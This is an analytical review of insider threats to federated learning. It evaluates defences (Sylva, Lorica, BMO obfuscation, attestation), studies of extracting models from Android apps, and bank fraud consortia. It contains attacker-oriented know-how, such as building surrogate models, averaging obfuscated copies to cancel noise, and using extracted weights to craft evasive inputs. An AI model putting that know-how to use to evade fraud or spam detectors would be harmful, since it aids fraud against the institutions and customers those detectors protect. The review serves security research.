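Adversarial training of a large model takes a lot of computation. In *Sylva*, Qi, Zhan and colleagues (2025) designed a procedure that needs less, for federations that start from a public pretrained model, as many now do. The procedure uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and learns a small correction to them. For a 768 × 768 table of weights, the correction is the product of a 768 × 4 table and a 4 × 768 table, so a client trains 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824.

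In Sylva's first phase, each client trains its corrections and its own final classification layer on adversarial examples, then uploads only the corrections. The server averages them, giving more weight to clients whose corrections resemble those of their nearest neighbours. In the second phase, each client retrains a few layers on ordinary data to recover some accuracy, choosing layers whose retraining should do little harm to robustness. Lorica, the extended version, uses a small additional network to choose the layers and filters out suspicious updates.

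Qi and colleagues consider one attacker who extracts the model from a deployed device and another who knows only the public pretrained model. They assume that training happens on secure devices that attackers can't reach, which rules out a malicious participant. But an attack that uses the victim's own weights is normally at least as strong as one that uses another client's similar model, so good results under white-box attack would also be reassuring about insiders.

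With 15 clients and a medium-sized vision transformer on CIFAR-10, Sylva classified 59.0% of unaltered pictures correctly and 55.0% under PGD attack. Its advertised improvements of 50.4% in ordinary accuracy and 29.5% in robustness are relative to the weakest combination of methods in the comparison, which scored 39.3% and 42.5%. Sylva beat the strongest competitor, which scored 54.7% and 46.2%, by about 4 and 9 percentage points. Lorica added roughly another point on the smaller and larger transformers.

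Some of these figures can't reflect a worst-case attack. The weakest combination did better under PGD (42.5%) than on unaltered pictures (39.3%). On CIFAR-100, Sylva scored 27.0% on unaltered pictures and 29.0% under an attack that changes only a few pixels. An attacker can always leave a picture as it is, so a competent attack can't raise accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ten-step PGD also did less damage to Sylva than the one-step method, when it should normally do more. Either the attacks were weak, or the models had adapted to altered pictures at the expense of normal ones. Either way, the 55% is a doubtful guide to what a determined attacker would achieve.

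Qi and colleagues did not attack one client's model with examples built on another's. Sylva's clients share a backbone and differ mainly in their last layer and a few retrained layers, so these differences may not protect them much against such an attack.

The reductions in memory use and time are more convincing. For the largest transformer, memory use fell from 11.4 to 6.6 gigabytes compared with conventional federated adversarial training, and uploading an update took about 1 second instead of 50. Computing time fell less, from 2,410 to 1,700 seconds for one pass over the data on a computer of the kind built into cars. At that speed, the full schedule of 50 rounds of five passes each would take one such computer almost five days.

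### Giving each client a different copy

*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) examines whether the seller of a model could stop an attack on one buyer's copy from working on the others by giving each buyer a slightly different version, without training each one separately. In *Mind Your Boundaries* (2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues propose boundary-aware model obfuscation (BMO), a fast way to produce such versions for apps that run a model on the user's device.

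BMO treats each row of a weight table as an arrow with a length and a direction. It adds random noise to the largest entries of the direction, rescales the result to length 1, and multiplies it by the original length. For example, the row (3, 4) has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). If the noise lowers the second entry to 0.6, the rescaled direction is (0.71, 0.71) and the new row is (3.54, 3.54). The idea is that the lengths largely determine the answers on ordinary inputs, while the directions shape the decision boundaries. The vendor does this once per copy, without retraining.

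Across four kinds of attack and four network designs, 68.7% of attacks built on one copy failed on another, compared with 22.3% under the best existing defence. Ordinary accuracy fell by about 1 point, to 97.5%. Fewer attacks failed in harder tests. Against a stronger attack on CIFAR-10, 35% to 61% of attempts failed, depending on the network, and ordinary accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points. On ImageNet, 39% to 62% failed.

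These rates count an attack as successful only if the victim's model gives the particular wrong answer the attacker chose, and any other wrong answer counts as a success for the defence. For an insider in a federation, any error is usually enough, so the insider would succeed more often than these rates indicate.

The bigger difficulty is that an insider has already received the model without obfuscation. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a "weak" attacker, who has only one obfuscated copy, from a "strong" one, who knows the original model. With the noise at its maximum, 89% of the weak attacker's attempts failed on other copies, but only 46% of the strong attacker's did. If the mail federation obfuscated the finished filter before handing it out, provider C could ignore its new copy and attack from the unobfuscated one it saved during the last round of training. BMO therefore suits a vendor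 that trains a model alone and sells it to outside customers much better than a federation whose customers also train the model.

The server could also obfuscate the copies it sends out during training, but nobody in this literature has tested that. It might fail against a client that saves copies over many rounds, because independent noise cancels out when copies are averaged. Averaging 25 copies of the same model would leave about a fifth of the noise. Zhang and colleagues include the strong attacker because they recognise that attackers might recover the original model by collecting many copies.

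Replacing the model after a leak is similarly weak against an insider. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024) studies how to produce successive versions of a model so that attacks on a leaked version transfer poorly to the next. It assumes that the owner can tell when a version has leaked. An operator could not recognise an insider's copy as a leak, and an insider in good standing would receive the replacement too.

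### What the defences cost and whether attackers adapted to them

| Defence | Attacker it addresses | Effect on ordinary accuracy | Main computing cost | Test against an attacker that adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated adversarial training | Outsider, or insider with only data | 93% to 80% on CIFAR-10 | Adversarial examples at every client | The insider attacked the hardened model, but the outsider's surrogate was not hardened |
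| pFedDef | Client with a personalised model | A further 14 points lost on CIFAR-10, none on CelebA | The same, for three networks | Averaged attacks by several clients, but no joint search over all three components |
| Singular-value filter | Client with its own local model | From −2.6 to +3.0 points compared with adversarial training | Adversarial training, and a decomposition of every picture | None reported |
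| Sylva and Lorica | Thief of a deployed model, or user of the public one | Better than other hardened models, but only 59% on CIFAR-10 for Sylva | Adversarial training with small uploads | White-box attacks with implausible results |
| BMO | Holder of one copy | 1 to 3 points lost | One quick calculation per copy | An attacker with the original model, but none that averages copies |

Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training because each step of PGD needs about as much as an ordinary training step. A client that built ten-step examples for half of its data before every pass would do roughly six times the usual work. Kim and colleagues found that pFedDef gained little from using more than five steps or altering more than 30% of the data. With five steps and 30% of the data, the client would do about two and a half times the usual work. Reusing the examples for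 several rounds reduces the work further. SAFE's clients take only one step, but training on one-step examples can leave a model vulnerable to multi-step attacks.

None of these defences has been reported as tested against an insider that has only data and hardens its own surrogate model. Federated adversarial training probably helps against such an attacker, because it is hard to imitate a hardened model with a small share of the data. An insider with a copy of the shared model is harder to defend against, and none of the trials shows that an operator can give every client the same accurate model and still stop one of them from fooling it.

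Keeping something secret from the attacker has worked better. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied the model that Gmail uses to identify file types. The model's weights were public, and changing 13 bytes of a file fooled it 90% of the time. They then developed a defended version for operators that can keep a small set of secrets. A well-resourced attacker that changed 50 bytes fooled the defended version only 20% of the time, and Google has deployed that version. Nasr and colleagues aimed to make attacks hard enough that the model was no longer the weakest part of the system, and they don't claim to have solved the problem of adversarial examples.

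## What deployed systems show about access and scale

A federation can hide information from its members only if it controls what reaches their machines. Li and colleagues rely on such control when they assume that an app like Gboard hides the global model from its users. Evidence from phones suggests that this protection is weak, and it may not exist at all in a consortium of organisations.

### Whether a phone's owner can read the model

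*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's production system for Android phones. In each round, the server picked a few hundred phones and sent them the current global model with instructions for training it. It later sent the resulting model back to phones, which used it to make predictions. A phone could therefore hold one copy of the model briefly during training and another for as long as the app used it. The training software cleaned up its temporary files after each task, so an owner would have had to interfere with it to keep the training copy, whereas the copy used for predictions had to stay on the phone.

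In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) used that second copy to try to show that a server could reconstruct what people had typed. They started with Gboard's real next-word model, extracted from the app, including its weights and its dictionary of 9,502 words. They don't report how much work the extraction took, but the app's protection evidently did not prevent it.

Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a phone uses one model for predictions and helps train another, so querying the prediction model reveals nothing about the one in training. This hinders a poisoner, who needs the model in training, but not an insider, who attacks the deployed model.

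Google has since redesigned the system. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which phones no longer train anything. Each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once. Training then runs on Google's servers inside trusted execution environments, which keep data secret even from the operator and can prove which program they are running. Phones never receive a half-trained model, but any phone that makes its own predictions still needs the finished one.

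It also makes the training program public so that outsiders can check Google's privacy claims. Some settings can stay private, but an attacker who wanted to simulate the federation could learn a good deal from the program about how the target was trained.

### How often apps give up their models

Gboard is a single case, but *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) analysed 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) did not protect their models at all. The researchers report extracting models from 66% of the apps that did protect them, using deliberately simple techniques.

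The 66% probably covers only the apps tested this way. The 18 different extracted models appeared in 347 apps, reported as 43% of all apps with protected models. Adding the 602 unprotected apps gives 949, or about two thirds of the total. Many of the extracted models recognised faces, read identity and bank cards or detected malware, which are tasks that somebody might well want to defeat.

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) collects later studies with similar results. One study of more than 200,000 Android apps obtained 16,500 models, with a success rate of 48.81%, or 33.83% counting each distinct model once. More advanced techniques worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps. Compiling a model into machine code also offers limited protection. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) recovered nearly identical models from 88 compiled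 programs. From eight more, whose weights had been stored at reduced precision, it recovered working approximations with an average accuracy of 72%. These were common research models, so the rates may not hold for commercial apps.

Another study in the review measured how much the weights help an attacker. Its researchers converted 92.6% of 244 models from real apps into a form on which they could run PGD. Attacks that used the recovered weights succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for ordinary black-box attacks. This gap is probably near the upper end of the advantage that weights give. Other researchers trained a substitute model on an app's answers and averaged a 66.60% success rate across ten real apps. A third group identified the public model that an app's developers had built on, and succeeded on over 70% of the apps. The studies tested different apps, so their rates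 are only roughly comparable, but a capable outsider can clearly do much better than 10%.

Nearly all of these apps had no known link to federated learning, and Tsiatsikas and colleagues excluded federated training from their review. In federated averaging, every selected client receives the whole model. This contradicts their claim that stealing a whole model is much harder in a federation because the model is split among many participants and protected by aggregation protocols. Their own background section describes the server sending the global model back to all participants. Aggregation protocols can hide clients' updates from the server, but clients still receive the model. How a model was trained makes little difference to how easily someone can copy it from a phone.

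If every user of an app receives the same model, an attacker can get white-box access by installing the app, without taking part in training. This weakens the case for worrying about insiders on phones in particular. Taking part in training gives an attacker an advantage mainly when the operator keeps the finished model on its own servers or gives each client a different version. An insider with only data is a realistic attacker when the model stays on the servers, and the simulations by Li and colleagues fit that case best.

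### What 3% of the clients means in practice

The main attack in those simulations used the data of 3% of the clients. *Federated Learning Of Out-Of-Vocabulary Words* (2019) reported that Gboard had over a billion installations in 2018, and 3% of that is over 30 million phones. In 2022, Suliman and Leith reported more than 5 billion downloads, though that count includes phones that people have since replaced.

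Google trains separate models for different languages, so neither number is the size of a single federation. Daly and colleagues give exact figures for one Japanese model. Under the old system, 35.5 million phones were available at some point during 38 days of training. Of these, 20.5 million never received a task, 6.5 million received one but never finished it, and 8.5 million contributed. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

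| Federation | Participants | 3% of the participants | One participant's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Gboard installations, 2018 | 1 billion | 30 million | 0.0000001% |
| Japanese Gboard model, old system | 8.5 million | 255,000 | 0.00001% |
| Japanese Gboard model, new system | 17.8 million | 534,000 | 0.000006% |
| Consortium of ten equal members | 10 | Less than one | 10% |
| Consortium of five equal members | 5 | Less than one | 20% |

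Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a cheap phone costs about $25. At that price, 534,000 phones would cost about $13 million and 30 million would cost $750 million. But new phones contain no useful data, so the attacker would need phones that people use and would have to read the data on them.

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it realistic for a poisoning attacker to control up to 0.1% of clients if it only has to tamper with their data, and up to 0.01% if it has to break into the devices. They did not estimate a figure for insiders. Reading a stranger's private data usually requires breaking into the device, so the lower figure is probably the better guide. In the Japanese federation, 0.01% is about 1,800 phones, far below 3%.

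The attacker may not need 3%, however, if success depends on the number of examples, which was 1,500 in the simulations. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that the average phone holds between 50 and 1,000 examples. If 1,500 examples were enough, an attacker would need between two and 30 phones. The requirement could therefore be anywhere from two phones to 30 million. Nobody has run the experiment that would narrow this range, which would vary the size of the federation while keeping the attacker's data fixed.

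Google's training also limits what a single phone gains from taking part. It uses differential privacy, which adds noise so that the finished model depends very little on whether any one device contributed. A phone's owner may still use its data to build a surrogate, but the data would help almost as much if the phone had stayed out of the training. The guarantee weakens quickly as one attacker controls more phones.

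### The member of a consortium

Members of a consortium are in a much stronger position. If ten members contribute equally, each legitimately holds 10% of the data.

Banks are an obvious example, since they have reason to pool what they know about fraud but can't share their customers' records. *Federated Learning Architecture* (2026) mentions a project by Google Cloud and SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks, to detect fraud in cross-border payments. Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026), who include staff of NVIDIA, J.P. Morgan, Bank of New York and Royal Bank of Canada, give a more detailed account in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*. They simulated five banks with 200,000 invented payment records each. About 0.5% to 0.6% of the payments were fraudulent, and each bank saw a different mix of fraud.

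They measured performance by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses fraud or flags honest payments. Models that each bank trained alone averaged 0.643. The federated model reached 0.903, close to the 0.925 of a model trained on all the records together. Banks also scored above 0.94 on types of fraud that were absent from their own training data.

Roth and colleagues assumed that all participants were honest, so they did not examine the security risk that these results imply. Even with a fifth of the data, an insider who had only one bank's records would build a rather poor copy of the shared model, especially for types of fraud unfamiliar to that bank. But plain federated averaging gives every bank the shared model. A dishonest employee with access to it could check how it responds to kinds of fraud that the bank has never seen, so in this federation the model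 would be worth much more to an attacker than the 20% of the data.

The available software does little to stop a client that trains honestly and attacks after deployment. A table by Chen and colleagues covers 14 federated-learning platforms from companies and universities, some of them only simulators. All 14 support federated averaging. Eleven list no security guarantee, and the other three list robust aggregation rules, which can't detect a client that trains honestly. Only one platform lists trusted execution environments. Operators can add their own protection, so the table doesn't show how secure actual deployments are.

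### Whether contracts deter an insider

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that model poisoning is impractical in a consortium because members are bound by contracts and use professionally maintained software. Both are weaker obstacles to an insider. Professional maintenance keeps strangers out, but a member's own staff have legitimate access to its data and often to the model. An insider also follows the contract throughout training. If provider C's contract with A and B covers only how it trains the spam filter, C can keep its mail archive and train a second model on it without breaching the contract.

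A better contract could forbid members from using the model or their training data to attack the shared system, and could require them to delete old copies. Using the results for fraud would be a crime in any case. Such terms should deter an established bank, which has a reputation to lose and little to gain from helping fraudsters. They would be less effective against an employee who sells a copy of the model, and would not deter a thief who never signed the contract.

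Deterrence also depends on the chance of getting caught. An attack after deployment is harder to trace than a poisoned update, which comes from a known member in a known round if the server can see individual updates. The altered message or payment comes from what looks like an ordinary customer, perhaps months later. Even if A realised that someone had designed a message to pass its filter, it would have little evidence that C was responsible.

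### What attestation checks

Attestation lets one machine prove to another which hardware and software it uses. Google's 2019 system used Android's attestation to admit only genuine phones and apps. Bonawitz and colleagues expected this to give some protection against poisoning from compromised devices, but they did not claim it would stop people from manipulating the model with unmodified phones. *Project Florida* (2023), a platform for federated learning, also requires a certificate of a device's integrity before it can join, and supports Google's and Huawei's integrity-checking services.

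*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype called Sentinel. Trusted hardware on the client records which steps the training program takes and how it uses the data, weights and gradients. The client signs this record together with a new number that the server issues each round, so the client can't reuse an old record. The server accepts the update only if the record matches the expected program. The prototype ran on Raspberry Pi computers with little extra time or memory.

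An insider would pass all of these checks, because its device is genuine and it trains as the server expects. Attestation of what a client did during training can't reveal what the client's owner intends to do with the data afterwards.

In some recent systems, servers attest to clients rather than the reverse. In Google's new design, the servers prove to the phones what they will do with the uploaded data. *Private Computation Space* (2026) describes an agricultural federation that also uses attested cloud servers to protect the data participants send. This protects participants from the operator, but an insider is a participant who threatens the operator and the other participants.

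Trusted hardware could help against insiders if it hid the model from the clients. Daly and colleagues mention an Intel system, OpenFL, which is designed to run trusted execution environments on the clients' machines, partly to keep the model secret. A consortium could also keep the finished model in such environments, so that its members would have insider access only to data. A member could still query the protected model without limit on its own premises, where the other members wouldn't notice. Daly and colleagues also note that current trusted execution environments have known security limitations.

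### What an attacker needs after deployment

An insider must get altered inputs to the target, and many federated models offer no worthwhile way to do this. Gboard, the best-documented deployment, is a poor target because someone who fools the next-word model on their own phone gets only a bad suggestion and has no obvious way to feed altered text to other people's keyboards. The same is largely true of Apple's use of federated learning to adapt Siri's speech recognition to individual users.

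Shejwalkar and colleagues also list credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank among the uses of federated learning. A credit applicant has a clear motive to manipulate the prediction and supplies some of the inputs. Fraud detection and spam filtering are similar, since the attacker submits the payment or message and profits if the model misclassifies it.

Even then, the attacker can't change every input freely. In the simulation by Roth and colleagues, the model relied on location for one type of fraud and on account age and payment amount for another. A fraudster can't make an account older overnight, and can choose a smaller payment, but the fraud may then not be worthwhile. None of the image experiments had such limits, so their success rates probably overstate what an attacker could achieve with payments.

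Shejwalkar and colleagues also argue that a criminal group that controlled enough phones to poison a model could earn money more directly by stealing passwords, faking clicks on advertisements or demanding ransoms. This argument about motive applies equally to a group that broke into thousands of phones to collect training data. It applies less to a consortium member, which already has the data.

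The attacker also has to act before the operator replaces the model. Google's new system trained an English model in three weeks, down from two months for the previous production model, so Google could in principle release new models more often. Frequent replacement would hinder a former member with an old copy, but not a current member, which receives each new version. If an insider has only data, its surrogate model would become outdated more slowly, at a rate that depends on how fast the task changes. Fraud and spam change quickly because the people behind them adapt, and the invented payment records did not reproduce this adaptation.

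### Why the lack of reported cases is weak evidence

None of the deployment descriptions or app studies discussed here reports a participant who trained a federated model honestly and later evaded it. Researchers carried out the successful attacks on real apps, and those apps were not known to be federated.

Such a case would be hard to recognise. A spam filter lets some spam through every day, and an altered message that gets past it looks like one more mistake. An operator that noticed the alteration would still have to work out that the sender had used a surrogate or a copy of the model, and then connect the sender to a member of the federation. The training records would not help, because the member's updates were honest. An organisation that managed all this might well prefer to settle the matter privately.

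If one attack in a hundred led to a public report, there would still be about a 60% chance of no reports after 50 attacks. The true reporting rate is unknown, but it would have to be much higher for the absence of reports to be strong evidence of how often such attacks happen.

Researchers have also mostly studied other questions. Daly and colleagues measured privacy and model quality, Roth and colleagues assumed that the banks were honest, and Sun and colleagues studied model theft without asking how the owners had trained their models. There may also have been few attacks to find. The largest federations train keyboard models, which nobody gains much by fooling, and an attacker who can copy a model from an app does not need to join a federation first.
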